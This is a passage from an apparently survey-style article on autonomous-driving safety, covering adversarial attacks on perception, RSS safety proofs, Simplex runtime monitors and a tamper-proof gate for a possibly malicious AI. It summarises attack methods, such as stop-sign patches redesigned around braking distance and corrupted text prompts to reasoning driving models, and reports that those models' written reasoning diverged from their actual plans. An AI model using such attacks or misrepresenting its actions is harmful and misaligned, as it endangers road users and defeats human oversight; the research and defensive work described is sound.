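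Such a score can mislead because of how the usual attack works. An attacker with a copy of the network calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the error, applies it, and repeats. One defence passes on only the strongest signals in each layer, so the output jumps erratically when the input changes slightly, which makes the calculation useless. Images that fool the network still exist, however, and someone who knows about the defence can look for them in other ways, such as trying many changes and observing the output.

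Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences, including this one, and circumvented all of them. Most were no more resistant than a baseline network. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one built for an earlier defence. When a defence had many parts, attacking one or two of them was often enough to defeat it. When combined with adversarial training, many defences gave less protection than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the tests had not established the value of the underlying techniques, not that the techniques are worthless.

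*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences make a strong one. One detector in the study runs a network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers unaware of it. He, Wei and colleagues searched for alterations that produced the same wrong answer on all three versions, and found that the combination was not much stronger than its strongest part. Three detectors that other researchers had designed independently also did little better when combined.

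Their explanation is that an altered image that fools one defence often fools others too. An adaptive attacker can therefore create a common-cause failure on purpose, so multiplying the defences' separate failure rates does not give a reliable combined rate. The experiments favour the attacker, who had full knowledge of the network and control over every pixel. Someone placing a sticker at the roadside has much less knowledge and control, and attack experiments on vehicles are needed to show how much difference that makes.

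### How an error grows or fades

A sensor error can cause harm only if it changes how the car moves. In another survey, *SoK* (2025), Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew up rules for how an error changes on its way to the brakes and steering. Sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors, can suppress the error if the unaffected sensors outweigh it. Tracking can turn an intermittent phantom object into a continuous one by bridging gaps between frames. Prediction can make a distant phantom urgent by extending its path into the car's lane.

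Zhang and colleagues give the example of attackers who use false lidar echoes to create phantom objects. Attackers find it difficult to place a phantom less than 5 metres in front of a car with modern sensors. A moving phantom further away is easier to create, and if the prediction model forecasts that it will cut in, the planner may brake as hard as it would for the closer one. Experts worked out these attack routes by hand, so the analysis shows what could happen but not how often.

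A protective mechanism can make an error worse. In the 2021 work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues simulated an attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane. OpenPilot's network detects the lane lines and separately predicts a path. When confidence in the lines falls, the planner relies more on the predicted path, which is sensible where the markings are worn. In the simulation, a patterned patch on the road lowered that confidence and also bent the predicted path towards the opposite lane. The planner therefore gave more weight to the corrupted path, and the car drifted by more than a metre. The researchers noticed that confidence fell before the car began to drift, so a planner could use the drop as a warning.

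How much an error matters also depends on its timing and on what the planner does with it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* compares two cases:

- A system fails to see a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead but detects it a tenth of a second later. The effect on the ride is too small to notice.
- A car travelling at 108 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, and the system misjudges its position by 5 metres. The error is less than 3.5% of the distance, but it can place the vehicle at the roadside when it is in the car's lane. The car should already be braking at 3 metres per second squared, and it does not brake.

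Longer gaps are more serious. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing sight of the vehicle in front for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, which further delayed braking.

Standard scores for object detectors do not reflect these differences, because they give all errors equal weight. A defence could improve the score by removing errors that would have faded anyway. Component-level results can therefore hide a danger, but they can also exaggerate one. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which attacks that fooled a model often failed to make the vehicle misbehave, largely because the attackers had not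 allowed for properties such as its steering rate or camera position.

### What layers can still achieve

Imperfect layers still lower risk. In the same calculations, if 5% of misses have a common cause, two sensors together miss about one obstacle in 20,000, compared with one in 1,000 for a single sensor. This is a twentyfold improvement, though far short of the one in a million expected if the sensors failed independently. Tramèr and Boneh's network trained against two attacks did better against an attacker who could choose between them than any network trained against only one. Even a defence that fails can make attacks harder. On handwritten digits, the strictest colour reduction that He and colleagues tested nearly tripled the average change an attacker had to make to an image, though they still considered the changes small.

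*ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Two or three such defences were rarely effective against every attack, but a larger and more varied collection could compensate for the weaknesses of its members. He and colleagues tested small combinations, so their findings conflict with this result less than they seem to. But a larger collection helps against an adaptive attacker only if no single change to an image fools most of its classifiers, which can only be tested by attacking the whole collection.

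Another layer lowers the total risk when it catches cases that the existing layers miss and its own errors and side effects do less harm than it prevents. For weather and worn parts, developers can estimate this by recording how often the layers fail together. For attacks, the estimate is credible only if the testers know about all the layers and try to defeat them together. In both cases, developers also have to count side effects on the whole car. A filter that waits a tenth of a second to confirm each detection may remove many phantoms, but five such filters in a row would use up the half-second the car had to spare in the earlier pedestrian example.

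## What can be proved about safe driving

Developers can measure how often defences fail only by collecting data, and very rare failures require an impractical amount of it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, estimates that showing a rate of one fatal error per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Developers would have to start again after changing even one line of the planning software. The paper proposes instead to prove that the planning is safe. A proof covers every situation, tested or not, that satisfies its assumptions, but gives no assurance when an assumption is false.

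### A safe following distance

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model expresses five rules of ordinary driving mathematically: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first rule has the easiest formula to work through.

Suppose two cars are travelling in one lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking the model assumes. The follower takes half a second to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², its guaranteed minimum.

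- During the response time, the follower travels 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It reaches 21 m/s.
- Braking from 21 m/s takes 21²/(2 × 4), or 55.1 metres.
- The car in front stops after 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres.

The follower covers 65.4 metres and the car in front covers 25, so the gap at the start must be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. The general formula is

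d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the follower's speed, u the speed of the car in front, ρ the response time, a the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, b its minimum braking and B the maximum braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Comparing the stopping positions is enough because the car in front loses speed faster than the follower. Once the follower is moving faster, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

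The rest of the proof uses induction. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the follower must respond within time ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next one begins from a safe position. When several cars are nearby, the follower calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rule and its counterpart for cars heading towards each other.

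The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The follower does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m |
| The follower takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| The follower can brake at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| The car in front can brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The car in front can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

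A developer can test the brakes of the following car but cannot know how hard an unfamiliar car in front might brake. If the following car keeps a gap of 40.4 metres and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 metres too short. In the worst case, the following car hits the one in front at about 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set values such as this braking rate, because they determine what every driver may assume about others.

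### Which assumptions are reasonable

The engineering association IEEE addressed this problem in a 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, which requires developers to consider reasonably foreseeable behaviour. IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a set of common scenarios, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model must put a limit on. When a car follows another road user, the only quantity is how hard that road user might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, possibly against the lights, the quantities include walking speed, how quickly the person changes direction and their response time. The scenarios also cover junctions where a building or a bus hides other traffic.

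Setting values for the limits is harder than listing which limits are needed. In January 2022, IEEE could cite only two regulatory precedents. German rules let a developer assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats system braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A later guide from IEEE (2024) covers methods for choosing and checking values.

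Measured pedestrian speeds vary widely. A literature review that accompanied the standard includes jaywalkers who averaged 1.8 m/s, others who reached 4.6 m/s, and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s. In the 2.8 seconds that the car in the earlier pedestrian example takes to stop, people moving at these speeds would cover about 5, 13 and 35 metres. If the car allowed only for the average speed, it would underestimate how fast many people move, but to allow for the fastest runner it would have to slow down for almost everyone on a city pavement.

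The standard sets no pass or fail criteria. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

### Switching to a backup in time

A distance rule protects people only if the car obeys it, and a learned planner may not. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), realistic systems with learned parts cannot yet be completely verified. Runtime assurance limits what the learned part may do while the system is running, so it does not require complete verification.

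The main design for this is called Simplex. An unverified planner proposes each command, and a monitor predicts where that command would leave the car. If a simpler, verified backup controller could still keep the car safe from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes control. In a vehicle, the monitor and backup together act as a safety checker that is separate from the planner.

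The unverified part can also be a human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

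The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy the safety rules now from states in which the controller can keep satisfying them indefinitely. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its backup controller can brake at 4 m/s², which stops it in 50 metres. The monitor checks commands ten times a second. At 52 metres from the obstacle, when the car could still stop in time, the planner sends a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car followed it, a tenth of a second later it would be 50 metres away, travelling at 20.2 m/s and needing 51 metres to stop, so the monitor must reject the command immediately. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical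 Systems* (2017) gives the general rule that control should switch to the backup when the system is in danger of leaving the safe region before the next check. A real monitor would also allow for delay in the brakes.

RSS fits this design well because its safe distance can determine when the monitor switches, and its prescribed braking can serve as the backup. The guarantee then holds for any planner, so developers can update the planner without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the planner. They also warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real vehicle behaves significantly differently from the mathematical model, for example because ice has lengthened its stopping distance.

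Engineers normally prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof, which allows more capable backups, including neural networks. In one case study, a system using neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

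According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a Simplex switch is limited by how well engineers can describe the region of states from which the backup can recover. The backup takes over needlessly if they make this region too small, and too late if they make it too large.

### Everywhere another road user could be

To check a manoeuvre, a monitor must compute where other road users might be while the car carries it out. A road user's reachable set contains every position they could reach under the stated assumptions. If the car's planned path stays clear of all these sets until the car has stopped, no behaviour within the assumptions can cause a collision.

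These sets grow quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and might brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the monitor has exact values for the car's position and speed, the possible positions cover 5 metres of road after one second and 20 metres after two. If the position could be off by ±0.5 metres and the speed by ±1 m/s, they cover 8 metres after one second and 25 metres after two. The position error adds a fixed length, the speed error adds a length proportional to time, and the unknown acceleration adds a length proportional to the square of time.

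Assumptions about behaviour can matter even more than measurement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian standing on a residential street will accelerate at 2 m/s² for at most half a second and then brake equally hard, moving no more than 50 centimetres in any direction. If the pedestrian kept accelerating for the 2.8 seconds the car needs to stop, they would cover nearly 8 metres.

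Exact sets can take too long to calculate, so software may use a simpler shape that contains the whole set. The proof remains valid, but the car also avoids places that nobody could reach. Avoiding collisions does not ensure progress, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether the car can still complete its trip after a command, for example without entering a restricted area.

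### A pedestrian missing from the calculation

All these calculations start from a list of road users with their positions and speeds. If the detector misses the pedestrian who steps off the kerb, they are not on the list, so the monitor finds the planner's command safe and the car drives on. This can happen even when every step of the proof is correct. A false detection can trigger an emergency stop on a clear road. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that RSS deals with planning and that the industry needs a comparable method for perception. It proposes a model that links missed detections, false detections and the traffic situations a car meets to the failure rate of the whole vehicle.

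Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this gap and proposed the three-way vote among sensing systems described earlier to address it. That vote is reliable only if the systems rarely fail together, so the proof about driving depends on a statistical claim that is much harder to establish.

### Blameless collisions and timid cars

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, not that it is never in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. They also prove that no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules, but pedestrians and human drivers will not all do so.

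On a road where cars have priority, the car may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. At 50 km/h, with the braking and response values from the following example, it needs 35 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car is not at fault for its speed, but it must still avoid the crash if it can. With the firmer braking in the original example, it stops after 23 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car hits them without having broken any rule. On a residential street the pedestrian would have priority, and the car would have to approach more slowly. The pedestrian's safety therefore depends partly on how the developer has classified the road.

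Hidden pedestrians are an even harder case. RSS lets the autonomous car assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out. That assumption would be dangerous beside the school bus described earlier. In another example, the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The car behind may not be able to avoid hitting it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for the crash.

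*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, compares a reckless cut-in with a comet strike and argues that the automated car is not responsible for the collision in either case. This may be a reasonable way to assign liability, but reckless cut-ins, unlike comet strikes, are common. The European requirement for general safety is about harm to people, whoever is to blame.

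A car that dropped the convenient assumptions would be too cautious for ordinary traffic. At a junction where a building hides the main road, it could never pull out if it had to allow for a hidden vehicle at any speed. On a motorway at 30 m/s, allowing for a stationary vehicle just beyond the car in front would require a gap of about 45 metres even with very hard braking, and drivers commonly keep much less. Choosing the assumptions therefore means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which mathematics cannot settle. A developer who relies on such a proof should also show how often real traffic breaks the assumptions, and how severe crashes are when it does.

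### Allowing for perception errors

One way to handle the perception problem is to include perception errors in the proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with a perception contract, which specifies the readings that a perception system may give for each true state of the world. The software works out all the states that could have produced a reading and acts as if the riskiest one were true. Suppose the sensors report a gap of 42 metres and the contract allows an error of 2 metres. The true gap could be as small as 40 metres, which is slightly less than the safe distance, so the car starts to respond.

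The corrected system provably stays safe as long as perception satisfies the contract and the states can be ranked by risk. This works well for errors in distance. Missed pedestrians are more difficult, because a contract that rules out misses may be false, while one that allows them anywhere implies that any stretch of road that looks empty might contain someone.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a probabilistic extension of RSS that uses the perception system's confidence in its picture of the scene to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the chosen action is safe. The bound is only as accurate as that confidence. If a network reports 99.9% confidence but is right 99% of the time, it is wrong ten times as often as the calculation assumes.

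Engineers can also add a detector that is simple enough to verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which runs a conventional lidar algorithm beside the neural network. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings, so obstacles farther away must be taller to be covered. With illustrative values of 0.01 for k and 10 centimetres for b, the guarantee covers an obstacle half a metre high up to 40 metres away. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 58 km/h. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed range is 20 metres and the maximum safe speed falls to about 39 km/h.

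This directly addresses the missed pedestrian, because the safety layer no longer depends on the network recognising a person. But the layer establishes only that an obstacle exists, and it still cannot detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Its only response is to bring the car to a complete stop, which makes the driving overcautious.

Bansal and colleagues reduce the needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the planner proposes an unsafe command, the safety layer sends back the limits that the command breaks and requests another. If the new command also fails the check, the safety layer imposes its own. Bansal and colleagues prove that the result is always safe under three assumptions: the check never approves an unsafe command, the car starts in a state from which a safe action is always available, and the safety software works within its stated limits.

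The safety layer can also use lane boundaries detected by the neural network, although safety standards normally prohibit this. Bansal and colleagues justify it partly by treating lane detection and obstacle detection as independent, since neither uses the other's output. But both may read the same sensors, so one dirty or blinded sensor could affect both.

### A gate that the AI cannot bypass

A sound monitor protects the car only if other software cannot alter or bypass it. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard designed to withstand even an AI that is deliberately trying to cause harm. In the paper's driving example, the AI runs on a separate computer with no direct connection to the steering, motors or brakes. Its commands go to a controller that checks them against a set of rules and passes, corrects or replaces them. For instance, if the AI requests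 too sharp a turn for the current speed, the controller reduces the steering angle to the permitted maximum. A security chip helps to verify digital signatures on the checking software and the rules, so altered versions will not load.

Transport specialists could write the rules and a public authority could approve them without relying on the AI's developers. This would be a form of human-in-command oversight that works faster than any person could intervene.

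Wang and colleagues prove that the controller will run only the genuine software with the genuine rules, given standard assumptions about cryptography. They also assume that the AI and the vehicle's controls are on physically separate devices, that attacks come through software or networks and not through the hardware, and that people can write adequate rules. The claim about safe commands depends on the rules being adequate. Formally, they assume a set of rules that makes every corrected command acceptable, then prove that the controller applies those rules. Whether the rules are complete is outside the scope of their work.

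The perception problem arises here too, because one of the sample rules tells the car to slow down or brake for obstacles, which the controller must first detect. Its checking software is kept simple and deterministic so that engineers can test it exhaustively, which rules out the large neural networks that usually recognise pedestrians. The controller would need a verifiable detector like the one in Perception Simplex, or have to rely on the AI's own perception.

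The tests give stronger evidence that the gate is secure than that the driving is safe. The system refused to load altered software or rules and stopped another program from reaching the controls. In the driving test, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned routes on grid maps. It succeeded on 90% of the 3 × 3 maps, 70% of the 5 × 5 maps and 10% of the 7 × 7 maps. When the gate rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for new ones, the model succeeded on all the maps.

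On a grid, nothing else changes while the planner tries again, but a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres during a half-second retry. Wang and colleagues also allow the gate to replace a forbidden command with no command, and a moving car would then keep moving. On a road, the rules would have to specify a safe braking manoeuvre, and the controller would have to start it while there was still room to stop.

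## What attack experiments show about the whole vehicle

Proofs about safe driving assume that the car's picture of the road is correct, or that its errors stay within known limits. Most published attacks are designed to make that picture wrong. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks on autonomous driving systems and defences against them. More than 86% of the work targeted perception, and none targeted prediction or planning.

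Shen and colleagues counted 63 attacks and defences, some from the same paper. For 90.5% of these, researchers measured the effect on a component, such as how often a detector missed an altered stop sign. For only 25.4%, they measured how the whole vehicle behaved (some did both). Among attacks on camera-based object detection, the most popular kind, the whole-vehicle share was 7.4%. Researchers who attack drones or speech recognition almost always test the whole system. Cost is probably one reason for the difference, since a suitable test vehicle costs about $250,000.

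Shen and colleagues therefore built PASS, an open platform that connects a driving system to a simulator and records both the detector's errors and the car's traffic violations. Other researchers can test their own attacks and defences in the same scenes, so the results are comparable. To demonstrate the platform, Shen and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector and tried them in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. One attack, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. It made the car run the sign at 10 mph, but not at any speed from 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks never succeeded.

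### Why the car still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied the same problem with measurements from a real road. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance, then simulated a car with those miss rates. Depending on the attack and the detector, the average miss rate ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. In ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), no attack made the car cross the stop line.

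The car stopped because of its object tracker, which keeps a record of each object even when the detector briefly misses it. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, the tracker creates a record after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in half of all frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that six particular frames in a row all miss the sign is 1.6%. At a 90% miss rate, the chance is 53%. With another published setting, the tracker deletes the record only after 40 misses in a row, and the chance at a 90% miss rate falls to 1.5%.

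For an attack to work, the detector also has to miss the sign at the right distance. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign in 53.1% of frames on average, but the detector found it in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away. The tracker therefore had the sign on record while the car still had room to brake.

The highest miss rate, 71.2%, is also misleading because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres that detector could not find a clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack made a clear difference only within 10 metres, which is too late to matter at 25 mph or more. At 10 mph, a car can stop in a few metres, so hiding the sign at close range can work. This helps explain why ShapeShifter succeeded only at the lowest speed. A slow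 approach also gives the attack more frames to outlast the tracker.

### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks around the car's braking distance. The new signs were meant to go undetected between the point where the detector could first find them and the point where the car had to start braking. A sign's apparent size doubles each time the distance to it halves, so at a steady speed the sign appears small for most of the approach. The new designs accounted for this, while earlier ones had given all sizes equal weight.

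| Detector | Average miss rate, original → redesigned | Miss rate on the critical stretch, original → redesigned | Runs past the stop line with the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph (after a further adjustment), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

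The average miss rates rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while violations rose from none to about 70% of runs. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have seen a moderately stronger attack and missed the change in the car's behaviour. The table omits some speeds because Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the car ran even a clean sign. These failures are hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which they reported none.

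The original result of zero violations also depended on the car's settings. At 35 mph, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations. With braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, which passengers would prefer because it is more comfortable, the attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. With the gentler braking, the car needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, and at that distance the attack hid the sign almost every time.

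Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. In the same simulator, the original version of a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector led to collisions in about 47% of runs. The redesigned version raised this to 82%. The finding that fooling the detector does not change how the car drives therefore applies to particular signs, speeds and settings, and applying it to people would be dangerous.

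### Tests on cars from dealers

Outsiders do not know the design of the detectors in commercial cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They used two freely available detectors to develop three published hiding attacks, then checked whether the cars' displays still showed the attacked stop signs and speed limits. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

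In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly in all three runs. In the other two, it missed a stop sign in all three. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% their designers had reported for transfer between academic models. The academic figures did not predict which attack would work. One of the two successes came from a method with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%, while a method with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

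Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. These cars store the sign and its position until they have passed it, whereas a tracker typically discards an object within three seconds. An attack meant to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign.

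This memory cannot explain every failed attack, though. Wang and colleagues tried six attacks on the one car without it, and all six failed. Both successful attacks were on a car that had the memory. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the academic ones for the attacks to transfer.

The test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, but at 35 mph it takes about 3. Suppose a car needs one second to memorise a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second. The attack would succeed in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph. The 28 failures are therefore weak evidence of how the same cars would perform at normal speeds.

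### The cost of remembering signs

Sign memory makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to plant a fake one. Suppose a car has m independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to succeed every time, which has probability p^m, while planting a fake one requires it to succeed at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^m.

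Over ten chances, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while an attack that creates a fake sign only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds 65% of the time. The defence therefore makes hiding attacks less effective but faking attacks more effective.

Wang and colleagues proved that, for equal success rates at each moment, faking a sign is always at least as likely to succeed overall as hiding one. They then recalculated published results with a version of these formulas that lets the success rate vary with distance. The success rate of one hiding attack fell from an average of 56.8% to 6.6%. For another method, which can both hide and fake signs, the recalculated rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking when the attacker knew the detector, and 12.4% and 64.2% against unfamiliar academic detectors. The tests on the four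 cars covered only hiding, so it is unclear how easily a fake sign would fool them.

A fake stop sign could make a car brake where drivers behind it do not expect it, and a fake speed limit could make it drive too fast. As with two sensors, the designer has to trade off missed detections against false ones.

The formulas also assume that the outcomes at the ten moments are independent, which is doubtful when the same sticker faces the same camera throughout the approach. If a single cause decided all ten outcomes, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and faking 10%, the same as without memory. The real figures probably lie between these and the ones the formulas give. The earlier simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues also assumed independence, because it dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses probably come in longer runs, which would make a tracker lose the sign more often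 than in the simulation.

### When one network does the driving

Engineers can add trackers and sign memories to a modular system, between the detector and the planner. A single learned model may have no separate detector and planner to put them between. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in *AD²*, using the popular driving simulator CARLA. The tests were closed-loop, so each steering or braking command changed the model's next sensor input. Both models used lidar as well as cameras, but the attacks did not target the lidar.

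Sahu and colleagues simulated three kinds of camera attack by altering the images. One blurred them, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and the third added faint patterns that create ghost objects. They measured the effect with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

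| Frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| 1 in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| 1 in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every camera frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Its score fell by more than 99%. Blurring one frame in 11, about two per second, still led to two collisions. The undisturbed lidar did not prevent these failures, so an extra sensor is no protection if the network has learned to rely on the camera.

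The other two attacks gave much less regular results. Transfuser barely moved when severe interference affected every frame, but scored a perfect 100 when it affected one frame in four. Interfuser did better in several attacked runs than in its normal run, which it failed to finish in time because it drove too cautiously. All the runs used the same 1,130-metre route, and each score appears to come from one run. In a simulator with moving traffic, a small change in timing can decide whether the car meets another vehicle at a junction. The heavy blurring clearly disabled both models, but the differences between milder attacks could be due to chance.

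Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the network's commands. This is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and nobody ran Interfuser with the controller switched off.

Some attacks are harder for a person to notice than blurred images or coloured stripes. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) report that almost invisible changes to camera images substantially degraded several kinds of end-to-end model in CARLA. Images designed to attack one model also worked on others, probably because many of these models use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Driving systems from different companies could therefore share this weakness.

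### Models that reason in words

Some recent driving models take text instructions and write out their reasoning before they plan a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They left the camera images unchanged and corrupted only the text, by changing capital letters, scrambling words or adding wrong characters, though a person could still understand the instruction.

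In closed-loop simulations of 50 recorded scenes, the corrupted text pushed Alpamayo 1 off course in 72% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. A car counted as off course if it strayed from the reference path by a set amount more than it did with clean text, for long enough to rule out a momentary wobble. These percentages measure the whole vehicle's behaviour, but they are not crash rates.

The same models seemed more robust in a test on recorded data, where their plans did not affect what they saw next. The attacker in that test could try many corruptions and keep the best, whereas the closed-loop test applied one random corruption at each step. Even so, the attacker changed the planned path significantly in only 34% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5. The two tests define success differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But small errors can build up in the closed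 loop, because a car that has drifted slightly sees a different view of the road and plans from there. The rest of the system absorbed the error in the stop-sign experiments, but here it probably made the error larger.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their driving. With corrupted text, the reasoning often changed while the path stayed much the same, and sometimes the path changed a great deal while the reasoning hardly did. In the recorded-data test, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1's path raised its rate of predicted collisions by nearly 6 percentage points, to 15.6%, while successful attacks on its reasoning lowered the rate slightly. This mismatch is a problem for human oversight because a remote assistant could not conclude from a sensible explanation that the car is about to do what it describes.

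It is unclear how often such text would reach a real car. Teymoorianfard and colleagues point to speech recognition as a source of errors, but speech software is more likely to produce a wrong word than random capitals. Malicious instructions in clean text had little effect on the models, which is mildly reassuring.

### How far the results apply to real roads

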